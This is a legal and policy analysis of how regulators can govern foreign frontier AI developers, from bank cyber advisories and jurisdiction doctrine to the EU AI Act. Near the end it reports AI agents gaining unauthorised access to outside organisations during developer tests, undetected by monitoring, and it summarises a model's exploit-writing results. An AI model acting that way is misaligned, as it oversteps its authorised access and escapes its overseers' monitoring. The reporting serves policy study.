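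Testing was also difficult without Mythos, the model that had prompted the advisory. The newsletter reported that the Indian software companies Infosys and TCS were testing their systems with Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to them. These systems included Finacle, the core banking software at many Indian institutions. Like CERT-In's tests with substitute models, the companies' tests could find real flaws but could not rule out others that Mythos would find.

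Many banks also rely on outside vendors for much of their cybersecurity. A Reserve Bank survey reported by Outlook Money (2026) found that Indian banks depend heavily on such vendors. When a regulator gives such a bank an order, the bank has to pass part of it on to its vendors through contracts.

The Reserve Bank later strengthened that chain. RBI's *Commercial Banks* directions (2026), dated 31 July, set out a full framework for technology and cyber risk, this time as directions rather than an advisory. DSCI (2026), an Indian industry body for data security, explains that banks' contracts must now give the Reserve Bank the right to audit and that banks must report incidents within six hours of detecting them. A company that connects cash machines will probably accept an audit clause because banks are its main customers. A frontier developer with more applicants for access than places can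 refuse the clause. If it does, and the rule covers its service, the bank has to do without the model and the developer loses one customer.

### Canada's technology-neutral approach

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), made milder demands. On 29 April it emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of Canadian banks and insurers, warning that models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" were shortening the time available to deal with risks. The email became public in July after Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy under Canada's access-to-information law, according to *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026). *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the wording as notable because regulators do not usually name products.

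The redactions probably conceal little. OSFI's bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from April, uses Claude Mythos Preview as its example and makes the same point in almost the same words, so it is very likely the one the email mentions. It lists measures that institutions "can consider", such as faster patching, stricter limits on movement between systems, AI tools for detecting attacks, and backups tested under realistic conditions. OSFI ties these measures to guidelines on technology, suppliers and resilience that it published between 2022 and 2024. The bulletin requires no gap assessment and sets no deadline.

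When Reuters asked about the email, OSFI said it takes a technology-neutral approach. "Our focus is not the technology itself," it said, but how institutions govern and manage the risks of using it. Naming Mythos is consistent with this approach, because the same measures would help against an attacker using any other capable model. A neutral rule also stays valid when the next model appears, and in 2026 that took months at most.

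The drawback of a neutral rule is that it doesn't specify how much institutions must do. OSFI's guidelines expect them to identify and reduce risks in a timely way. Repairing vulnerabilities monthly might have met that standard in 2022, but it could be reckless against an attacker who can write an exploit overnight. OSFI used the bulletin to tell banks that the meaning of "timely" had changed, without amending the guidelines, and naming a model was a quick way to show them how much it had changed.

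On 13 July, after receiving the questions from Reuters, OSFI published a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about institutions' own use of AI. It suggests that they rehearse an outage, keep manual procedures for work that AI supports, and check whether they could move to another AI supplier. OSFI's two bulletins cover much the same topics as clauses 4 and 5 of the Indian advisory. The main difference is that the Reserve Bank asked for a board-approved plan by a fixed date. No public evidence yet shows whether Indian or Canadian banks improved more.

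### Supervising the supplier directly

When many banks keep their records with the same cloud company, negotiating separate contracts is a poor way to make that company more reliable. Some legislators have therefore let financial regulators oversee the most important technology suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, securities and insurance, designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider the disruption its failure would cause, the importance of the institutions that rely on it, and how easily those institutions could replace it. One of the authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an investigation, the overseer can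 penalise it daily by up to one per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

The overseer cannot impose that penalty on a supplier merely for rejecting a recommendation. In that case, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts, so DORA's final sanction again acts on the supplier indirectly, through the banks.

DORA's rule on EU subsidiaries works the same way. Once the authorities designate a supplier from outside the EU, it has twelve months to set up a subsidiary in the EU. If it does not, EU financial institutions may not use its services. The prohibition formally applies to the institutions, over which the EU clearly has jurisdiction. A subsidiary gives the overseer a local company to deal with, but DORA does not require the supplier to move its computers, so an American developer could set up a subsidiary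 in Dublin and keep running its model in Virginia.

Under a 2023 law, Britain's Treasury can designate companies as critical third parties. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the financial regulators can gather information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. The regulators oversee only the systemic services that the companies provide to the financial sector. Three of the four are Irish or Luxembourg companies, so a designated company does not have to be a British subsidiary.

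Neither regime's designations included a specialist frontier developer. The European authorities' first DORA list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on that list or among Britain's four. Google and Microsoft also train models, but they were designated as cloud companies. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the British parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the government in April for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026. The government had designated the cloud companies by July.

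When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, British regulators may be able to ask Amazon how it would restore the service after a failure. But Amazon's designation gives them no say over whom Anthropic gives access to its most capable model or what safeguards Anthropic builds into it.

Both governments can designate more suppliers as critical, and they will have good reason to if enough banks come to depend on one developer's model. But the tests for designation measure dependence, and the regimes were not designed for developers that can endanger a bank without supplying it. In the spring of 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview worried supervisors around the world while very few banks were using it.

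Such a regime helps with flaws in shared technology. If Amazon repairs a weakness in its cloud, every bank that uses it benefits. Bailey, who supports the British regime for this reason, also warned about important suppliers that fall below the threshold for designation. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, likewise said that critical status "is not the boundary of what matters". Volunteers who maintain open-source components are even harder for regulators to reach, though a bank may run their code in its payment system.

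### The Federal Reserve without the model

In April 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview. The Federal Reserve itself could not use the model for at least three months afterwards. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access for the Federal Reserve and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC could not establish whether the central bank obtained the model later that month.

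The episode shows that distance from the developer's home country is only part of the problem. The Federal Reserve and the developer are both American, and the Federal Reserve still had to wait. JPMorganChase, which it supervises, had been a named partner from the first day, so for those months the bank could learn more about the threat than its supervisor could.

This weakened the Federal Reserve's supervision to some extent, because a supervisor that cannot run the model has trouble judging whether a bank's tests were thorough. It can demand the bank's results, but those are of little use in assessing a second bank with different software. The Federal Reserve also runs its own payment systems, which needed the same scrutiny. Most of what the Reserve Bank of India and OSFI recommended in April, such as faster repairs, separated systems and tested backups, requires no access to any particular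 model. CNBC therefore seems too pessimistic in questioning whether work on vulnerabilities could even begin without Mythos.

A supervisor can also use expertise from another part of its government. Bailey told the committee that the Bank of England draws on the AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview in April, and on the National Cyber Security Centre. He saw some restriction on access as an important part of managing the risk, because whatever helps defenders can also help attackers. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) nevertheless listed "differing access" to AI capabilities as one reason for increased cyber risk.

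By November, Federal Reserve staff were preparing contingency plans for several AI outcomes, from an economic boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). A central bank does not need anyone's permission to make such plans.

### Problems that no single bank can fix

Indirect regulation normally works one bank at a time, but many banks run the same software. The ESRB concluded in July that efforts by individual institutions are unlikely to be enough when a flaw affects a critical supplier, a shared technology or a widely used open-source component. One exploit may then work against dozens of banks on the same day. Smaller banks would struggle most, because much of the cost of defence, such as paying for specialist staff and security software, does not shrink with a bank's size.

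DORA requires most EU financial institutions to keep a register of their technology suppliers, and supervisors can use these registers to find shared weak points. The ESRB notes that some institutions are exempt and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain. For example, a supervisor might see that forty banks use the same payment software but not that it relies on a component maintained by two volunteers.

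Uncertain access to AI models is a further weakness. All but one of the leading AI companies that serve the EU's financial sector are headquartered outside the EU, and the ESRB warned that European banks cannot count on getting future models. It issued this warning while a US export order was keeping Anthropic's newest models from the company's customers, which may have influenced its judgement. Its three attack scenarios are hypothetical, and it gives no probabilities for them. But the argument about shared software does not depend on the order or the scenarios.

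The Bank of England is trying to extend indirect regulation to the whole financial system. Bailey wrote that its stress tests would probably have to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The Bank was also considering whether the most important services need a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum level of service, or the ability to rebuild from empty machines ("bare metal"). These measures still work through banks and do not regulate the model, but they would deal with a failure that no individual bank's plan covers, such as several large banks losing their payment systems in the same week.

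Seven weeks later Bailey addressed the model itself in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of major economies. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In the letter, which the FSB published on 31 August, he called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. According to the FSB's summary (2026), he wanted financial firms to strengthen their recovery plans and the resilience of their common suppliers. He also called on governments to support the safe and responsible release of models "as a priority", and warned that many countries still had no safeguards for this.

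Bailey was behind both the letter and the Bank of England's findings, so they are not independent evidence. It is still significant that the head of the FSB, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, did not think regulating banks was enough. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes him as writing that the risks "will not respect national borders". The FSB cannot give orders to a developer, and it promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate. Governments have to make the rules on releasing a model, and most of the ministers who received the letter had no frontier developer in their country to apply them to.

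## When a state may apply its law to a developer abroad

A country without a frontier AI developer can still pass a law that covers foreign developers, and international law often permits this. Getting a company in San Francisco or Beijing to obey is much harder. Most disputes so far have ended with the government having a respectable legal claim but little means of enforcing it.

### The powers to make rules, to judge and to enforce

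Lawyers divide jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over people and events, into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to apply the state's rules to people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of its courts to hear a case. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, for example by seizing money, searching an office or arresting someone.

Suppose India passed a law requiring any frontier model that endangers Indian banks to pass a security test before its developer releases it anywhere in the world. Parliament would be prescribing when it passed the law, and an Indian court would be adjudicating if it heard a case against an American developer and fined it. If the developer did not pay, Indian officials could take the money from its bank account in Mumbai. They would need an American court to take it from an account in California, and courts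 traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines.

No general treaty sets out a state's powers over conduct abroad. These powers come from custom, meaning practices that states follow and accept as law. The legal scholar Ryngaert writes in *International jurisdiction law* that states may regulate some conduct abroad but can generally enforce their laws only on their own territory, although this limit has come under pressure in cyberspace. He adds that most conflicts between states concern regulatory laws, while private lawsuits have caused little friction. An Indian bank that sued a foreign developer for breach of contract would therefore be less likely to cause a diplomatic dispute than an Indian regulator that ordered the developer to change its model.

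Authority over acts abroad was once unusual. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) attributes its growth partly to the rising number of multinational corporations.

### The accepted grounds, applied to a foreign model

A state normally needs a recognised link to the conduct it wants to regulate. Ryngaert lists five such grounds: territory, the nationality of the person who acts, the nationality of the victim, the protection of the state's security, and universality. Universality covers crimes such as piracy that any state may punish, and nobody seriously proposes to treat the release of a model that way. Effects on the state's territory sometimes count as a separate ground and sometimes fall under a broad reading of territory. The American Law Institute, whose "restatements" of the law carry weight with US judges, covers effects in a separate section, reproduced in H2O's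 *Territorial Principle*, which says that a state may regulate conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory".

**Territory** is the strongest basis for jurisdiction. A developer that sells subscriptions in India or runs its model in an Indian data centre is acting in India, and few would dispute that Indian law applies to that activity. But training, testing and the decision to release a model usually happen abroad. Many states claim jurisdiction over an entire offence if one element of it took place on their territory. Ryngaert considers some of these links too weak, such as an email that only passed through a local server, because the sender could not have expected that country's law to apply. A request to a model that crosses a country on its way between two others would be a similar case.

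**Nationality** favours the home state. The United States may regulate an American developer's conduct anywhere, and hardly anyone contests this. An affected state could use the same ground only to regulate its own people. It could forbid its citizens to work for a foreign developer, for instance, but that would hurt the engineers more than the company.

**Protection of vital interests** allows a state to act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* limits this ground to certain conduct "directed against the security of the state" or a few other state interests. That covers spies who use a model to break into a ministry, but probably not a developer that releases a general-purpose model worldwide, because the developer isn't targeting anyone.

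**Harm to nationals** is the most disputed of these grounds. If an attacker uses an American AI model to steal the savings of Indian customers at a bank in Singapore, India might claim authority over the developer because the victims are Indian. States have mostly used this ground for serious violence such as terrorism, and it would be a weak basis for telling a company how to test its software.

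For a developer that has no customers in the affected state, that leaves effects.

### From the *Lotus* to the effects doctrine

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled that Turkey could try a French officer over a collision on the high seas. The French mail steamer *Lotus* had hit the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on 2 August 1926, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that only French courts could try a man for what he did on a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court, which decided for Turkey by its president's casting vote.

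The judgment restricts enforcement much more than prescription, which is deciding what conduct a law covers. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. Within its own territory, it has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its law to acts abroad unless a rule forbids it. The judges found no rule that forbade Turkey to prosecute. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish soil, and courts in many countries already regarded an offence as committed where its effects occurred.

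One argument against Turkey was that Demons had not meant to harm anyone, so the offence could not be located where the victims died. The judges replied that international law contained no such rule. This helps an affected state, because a developer whose model is used to rob a bank does not intend the robbery either. But Demons had also sailed into a Turkish port, where the police could arrest him. An affected state has no similar way to enforce its law against a developer with no staff or money there.

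The *Lotus* is weak authority on its own. Ryngaert writes that states do not fully follow its liberal approach and tend to rely on one of the recognised grounds of jurisdiction. States have also reversed its result by treaty for collisions at sea, so today only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country could normally prosecute him.

The effects doctrine then developed in competition law. It holds that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. In the 1930s French, German, Swiss, British and Canadian aluminium producers ran a cartel through a Swiss company. From 1936 members had to pay a royalty on production above their quotas, and shipments to the United States counted towards those quotas. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (*Alcoa*, 1945), the Second Circuit held that the agreement broke US law if its members meant to affect US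 imports and did affect them. Once the government had proved intent, the Canadian company had to prove that imports had not been affected, and it failed to do so.

The judges also set a limit. They wrote that almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America "may have repercussions in the United States", and they assumed that Congress did not want to punish every agreement to make such a cut. But they were interpreting an American statute and said they could not look beyond their own law. A national court may apply a statute that other countries think goes too far, and no higher court will automatically correct it.

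The European test depends on foreseeable effects rather than intent. In 2006 and 2007 the American chipmaker Intel made agreements with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo about chips for delivery in China. The European Commission treated them as part of a strategy to keep notebooks with a rival's chips off the market, including in Europe. Intel replied that any effect in Europe was indirect and negligible. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Commission's jurisdiction. It held that EU competition law applies when conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Probable effects are enough, and judges have to look at the company's conduct as a whole, because otherwise a company could divide one strategy into pieces that are each too small to count.

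A developer could defend itself under *Alcoa* by showing that it never meant to affect the country applying its law, but under the European test it would have to argue about the effects themselves.

### The affected state's argument

Put together, these cases give an affected state an argument like this:

1. A state may apply its law to conduct abroad that has substantial, foreseeable and direct effects on its territory.
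2. The release of a model that can write exploits has substantial effects here.
3. The developer could foresee them.
4. They follow directly from the release.
5. Therefore this state may apply its law to the developer.

The requirement that effects be substantial is hard to apply to software, because a new model changes how quickly companies in every country have to patch their systems. If that counts as a substantial effect, each state has authority over every important release. The court in *Alcoa* refused to go this far for trade in aluminium, and software crosses borders more easily. An affected state can set a high threshold in its statute, such as the failure of a national payment system, and exclude the general cost of better security. But a high threshold makes the claim harder to prove. At the end of August 2026, the effects of Claude Mythos Preview on most countries were still largely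 preparation for attacks that nobody had yet seen on a wide scale. The state would therefore have to rely on probable effects, as the European judges allowed in Intel's case.

Foreseeability looks easier to establish. After announcing what Mythos could do, Anthropic could hardly say it didn't foresee attackers using a similar model against a foreign bank. Ryngaert worries instead about whether a person can foresee that a particular country's *law* will apply. Someone who posts a text online can't know every criminal law in the world, and Ryngaert thinks it problematic to apply the law of a country whose users that person never targeted. A small developer could fairly make the same complaint, but a company with a legal department and customers in dozens of countries could not, at least if the state published the rule well before it took effect.

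The claim that the effects are direct is the most doubtful, because after the model is released an attacker still has to choose a bank and decide to steal from it. The developer's terms of use forbid this, and its filters are meant to prevent it. The European judges found that Intel's conduct could have an immediate effect even though Lenovo's managers also made their own decisions. But Intel wanted Lenovo to decide as it did, whereas a developer usually wants the attacker to fail.

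An attacker's choice to do harm is a strong reason not to make the developer pay for a particular theft. It is a much weaker reason against requiring developers to maintain and test safeguards, since such a rule exists because some users will choose to do harm. Many countries similarly require sellers of certain chemicals to check their buyers, although anyone who builds a bomb does so by choice. The objection that the attacker chose to do harm does not apply when the developer's own agent enters a foreign computer and no attacker is involved.

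Even if this argument holds, about 190 other states could make it about the same developer, and international law does not rank their claims. Companies that sell cars or medicines already obey the rules of many countries at once, so the number of states alone doesn't defeat the argument. The main difficulty is conflicting duties, which arise if one state demands a report that another forbids, or if forty states each want a month to test a model before its release. Ryngaert describes a "considerate design", in which the legislator grants exemptions and defers to rules that another country already applies. This has helped some far-reaching laws avoid protest. An affected state could, for example, accept a test by Britain's AI Security Institute instead of insisting on its own. It would give up some control but probably gain a rule that developers can follow.

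The argument is therefore most convincing when a state imposes a modest duty, such as keeping safeguards in place or reporting a dangerous flaw, on a large developer that already does business in the country. It is least convincing when the state fines a company with no customers there for a stranger's misuse of its model.

### Statutory hooks in India, South Korea and China

Several Asian legislatures have set their own rules for when their laws apply to conduct abroad. None of the clauses below was written specifically for attacks that use a foreign frontier model.

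| Law | Link to conduct abroad | Local contact | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Information Technology Act 2000, section 75 | The offence or contravention involves a computer in India | None under this section | Depends on the offence |
| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, section 3 | Processing of personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in India | A data protection officer in India, if the government classes the company as significant | Up to 2.5 billion rupees; possible blocking after repeated penalties |
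| South Korea, AI Basic Act, articles 4 and 36 | Acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea | A domestic representative, for large foreign companies | Up to 30 million won |
| China, Cybersecurity Law as amended from January 2026, article 77 | Activities abroad that endanger China's cybersecurity | None under this article | Freezing of assets and other sanctions, if the consequences are serious |

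India's Information Technology Act applies to someone in Moscow who breaks into a computer in Mumbai, whatever their nationality, because the computer is in India. To apply the act to the developer of the AI model the intruder used, India would also have to show that the developer itself violated the act. The closest provision makes anyone who assists unauthorised access liable for compensation. Selling a general-purpose model with filters against this use probably doesn't count as assistance, though an Indian court might decide otherwise if the developer knew the filters didn't work.

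The data protection act applies to a developer abroad only if it does business with people in India. It covers, for example, an American developer that offers a chatbot to Indians and stores their conversations in Virginia. It does not cover a developer with no Indian users, even if attackers use its model against Indian banks. The act also excludes data that people have made public themselves, so it may not cover much of what developers collect from the web for training.

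South Korea's act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to the effects doctrine, because an effect on Korean users is enough for it to apply. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it is large enough, for example if it averages a million Korean users a day. The representative submits safety documents to the government, and if it breaks the rules on these tasks, the law treats the violation as the developer's own. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative. Officials then know whom to call and where to send an order. But the Korean act's maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, would not change a frontier developer's plans, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

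The Korean safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why such thresholds miss some capable models. If a model can try a problem many times or reason for longer in use, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴. Such a model could endanger Korean banks and still fall below the threshold.

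China's clause resembles the protective ground more than the effects doctrine. Before the amendment, it covered foreigners who attacked or damaged critical information infrastructure, such as power and payment systems. It now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, though the authorities may freeze assets only if the consequences are serious. The wording is so vague that the authorities could try to apply it to an American developer whose model helped an attacker. A freeze would hurt a company with property in China, but it would have little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models there.

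### What happens when the company says no

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and built a search engine that identifies people for police forces and other agencies. Although it is not a frontier developer, it affects people in countries where it has no office, and European regulators have had years to try to stop it.

Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview just over £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people living in Britain. Unlike India's act, European data protection law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour, even if they sell nothing locally. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because the company by then served only foreign police and security agencies, whose activities lay outside the law. In October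 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues.

The Dutch regulator faced fewer legal obstacles. In September 2024 it announced a fine of €30.5 million against Clearview, with up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Clearview had not filed an objection, so it could no longer appeal. The company replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The regulator conceded that earlier fines elsewhere in Europe had not changed Clearview's behaviour, and said it was looking into whether the company's directors were personally responsible. A director who flew to Amsterdam would, like Lieutenant Demons, be within the territory of the state claiming jurisdiction. The only threat the regulator could certainly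 carry out was against Dutch organisations, which it warned to expect heavy fines for using Clearview.

Italy's case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved much faster. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. On 30 January the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data. Even after the order, people in Italy could reportedly still open the service in a web browser.

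A second Italian regulator, the competition and consumer authority, had more success. In June 2025 it opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its model can invent facts. It closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek had denied any connection with Italy, but within twelve months it was negotiating with Italian officials. The second authority asked for much less, which surely helped. DeepSeek also had users in Italy it may have wanted to keep, whereas Clearview had no European customers to lose.

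Frontier developers mostly resemble DeepSeek in this respect. They have subscribers, offices and sales staff in many countries, and a government can threaten the business they do within its territory. It has much less leverage once a developer has published a model's weights. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and the Italian order about users' data did not stop anyone in Italy from downloading them.

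### Kimi K3 and the model that nobody can withdraw

China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An affected state that wanted to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights had eleven days after the release and four after the assessment.

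The exploit-writing test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have helped an attacker less than this comparison implies. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

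These were preliminary results from a few tests, but they indicate that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. Its lag behind frontier models may not last. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber capability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during the year.

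TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own computers. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a contract term will not deter someone who already plans to rob a bank.

The affected state's argument is stronger here in that Moonshot could not easily say after 23 July that misuse was unforeseeable, because two governments had published the finding about its safeguards. But the argument is weaker in other respects, because Moonshot offered the weights to everyone and did not aim them at any country. The link between Moonshot's decision and the damage is also less direct, since the attacker may have retrained the model or downloaded a copy that someone else had changed.

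Even if a court accepted the whole argument and Moonshot complied, every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would remain in use. With a closed model, getting the developer to comply would be the hardest part, because the service would then stop or change for everyone.

The available evidence also differs between closed and open models. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, a study of money-laundering controls, argue that regulatory power increasingly depends on whether conduct is visible in data systems, wherever it takes place. When an attacker uses a closed model, the developer usually has a record of the requests and can close the account. If the attacker runs Kimi K3 on a private computer, nobody else sees the requests.

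A government can still regulate whoever hosts the model on its territory. It could require cloud companies to identify their customers, keep records and cut off anyone who uses a hosted model for attacks. Ansari finds that many such controls already exist in commercial products, and that some controls outside the model still work even if a user retrains it to remove its built-in safeguards. But these controls depend on a cooperative host, and an attacker can use a computer in another country. Ansari also treats private copies of open-weight models as a gap in the controls' coverage.

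A ban on the model would mainly affect people who obey the law. Indian companies that waited months for Mythos could download Kimi K3 as soon as its weights were released and use it to look for flaws in their own software. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries that depend on foreign developers, though they warn that the hedge is more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. They add that the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A bank can fix those whichever model the attacker has.

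For open-weight models, a legal duty on the developer therefore has to take effect before publication. China can impose one on Moonshot directly. Any other government has to use the days or weeks before release to offer Moonshot something it cares about, or threaten to withhold it. The most obvious candidate is permission to sell Moonshot's hosted service to customers in that country.

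## Market access as the basis for authority: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bases authority on access to the EU market. It binds a developer that offers a model to customers in the EU, even if the company is based in San Francisco or Beijing and trained the model there. A government that relies on the effects doctrine has to show that conduct abroad has substantial effects at home. The European Commission, the EU's executive, mainly has to show that the developer brought the model to the EU market, which is much easier to prove. A company with European customers also risks losing business there if it refuses to cooperate. But a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

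### How the Act reaches a developer abroad

Article 2(1)(a) covers "providers", the Act's word for developers, that place a general-purpose AI model on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. Payment does not matter either, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the safety research organisation Apollo Research. A limited release may therefore be enough. The Commission could argue that Claude Mythos Preview entered the EU market when the first European company received access, whether or not that company paid.

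Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before entering the market. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers officials' questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it has to end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The representative need not own anything that officials could seize, so officials' leverage comes from the developer's European sales.

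All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. Article 55 then requires the developer to:

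- evaluate the model, including by attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

The risks include cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

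These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, quotes the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, as saying that it may restrict a model's availability in Europe in extreme cases. The Act also allows the office to withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach three per cent of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

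The Commission's power to test models is unusually broad. In July the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what officials may ask for, including the source code, the weights and access to the computers that host the model. Officials can demand as much access as the developer gives its own employees and require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers tried. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, after checking whether those experts had contracts with the developer in the previous twelve months.

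In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it first finds an apparent breach of the Act. It therefore cannot use this power against a dangerous model unless the Act covers the conduct in question.

Recalling a model that runs on the developer's servers would cut off European customers. It would not stop the developer from running the model in California, or an attacker in a third country from using it against a European bank. It would also do little to contain a model that has already escaped from a test.

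### Different rules for models and systems

The Act regulates a model such as GPT-5 separately from a system such as ChatGPT, and it can reach systems in more ways than models. A system comes under the Act when its developer sells it in the EU or puts it into service there, including for its own use. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system, which it calls "deployers". Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU.

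Suppose a company in Ohio ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon, using software it has never sold in Europe. The Act applies to the company because the employer uses the ranking in France.

This rule probably doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a European computer from abroad. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the rule as covering output that someone intends for use in the Union, and a developer whose agent escapes has no such intention. Even if a court treated an intrusion as output, the Act's rules for systems would apply, but not the Article 55 duties, which cover models.

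The strictest rules for AI systems cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They would be poorly suited to an escaped agent, and they do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The AI Office's first requests

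The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test used a model that OpenAI had not released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the agents' activity and that an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

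By then the AI Office had started to use its new powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler founded a company that acts as EU representative for model developers, so he has first-hand knowledge of the requests but also an interest in making them sound demanding.

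The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which left some doubt about whether developers had to answer. Under the new rules for AI systems, the recipient of a "simple request" may decline to answer but must not give false information. Article 91, which covers models, however, requires the provider to supply the information, and the Act allows a fine if it does not. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also said that requests would become mandatory in August, Agence Europe reported. A developer that relied on the title and did not answer would be taking a considerable risk.

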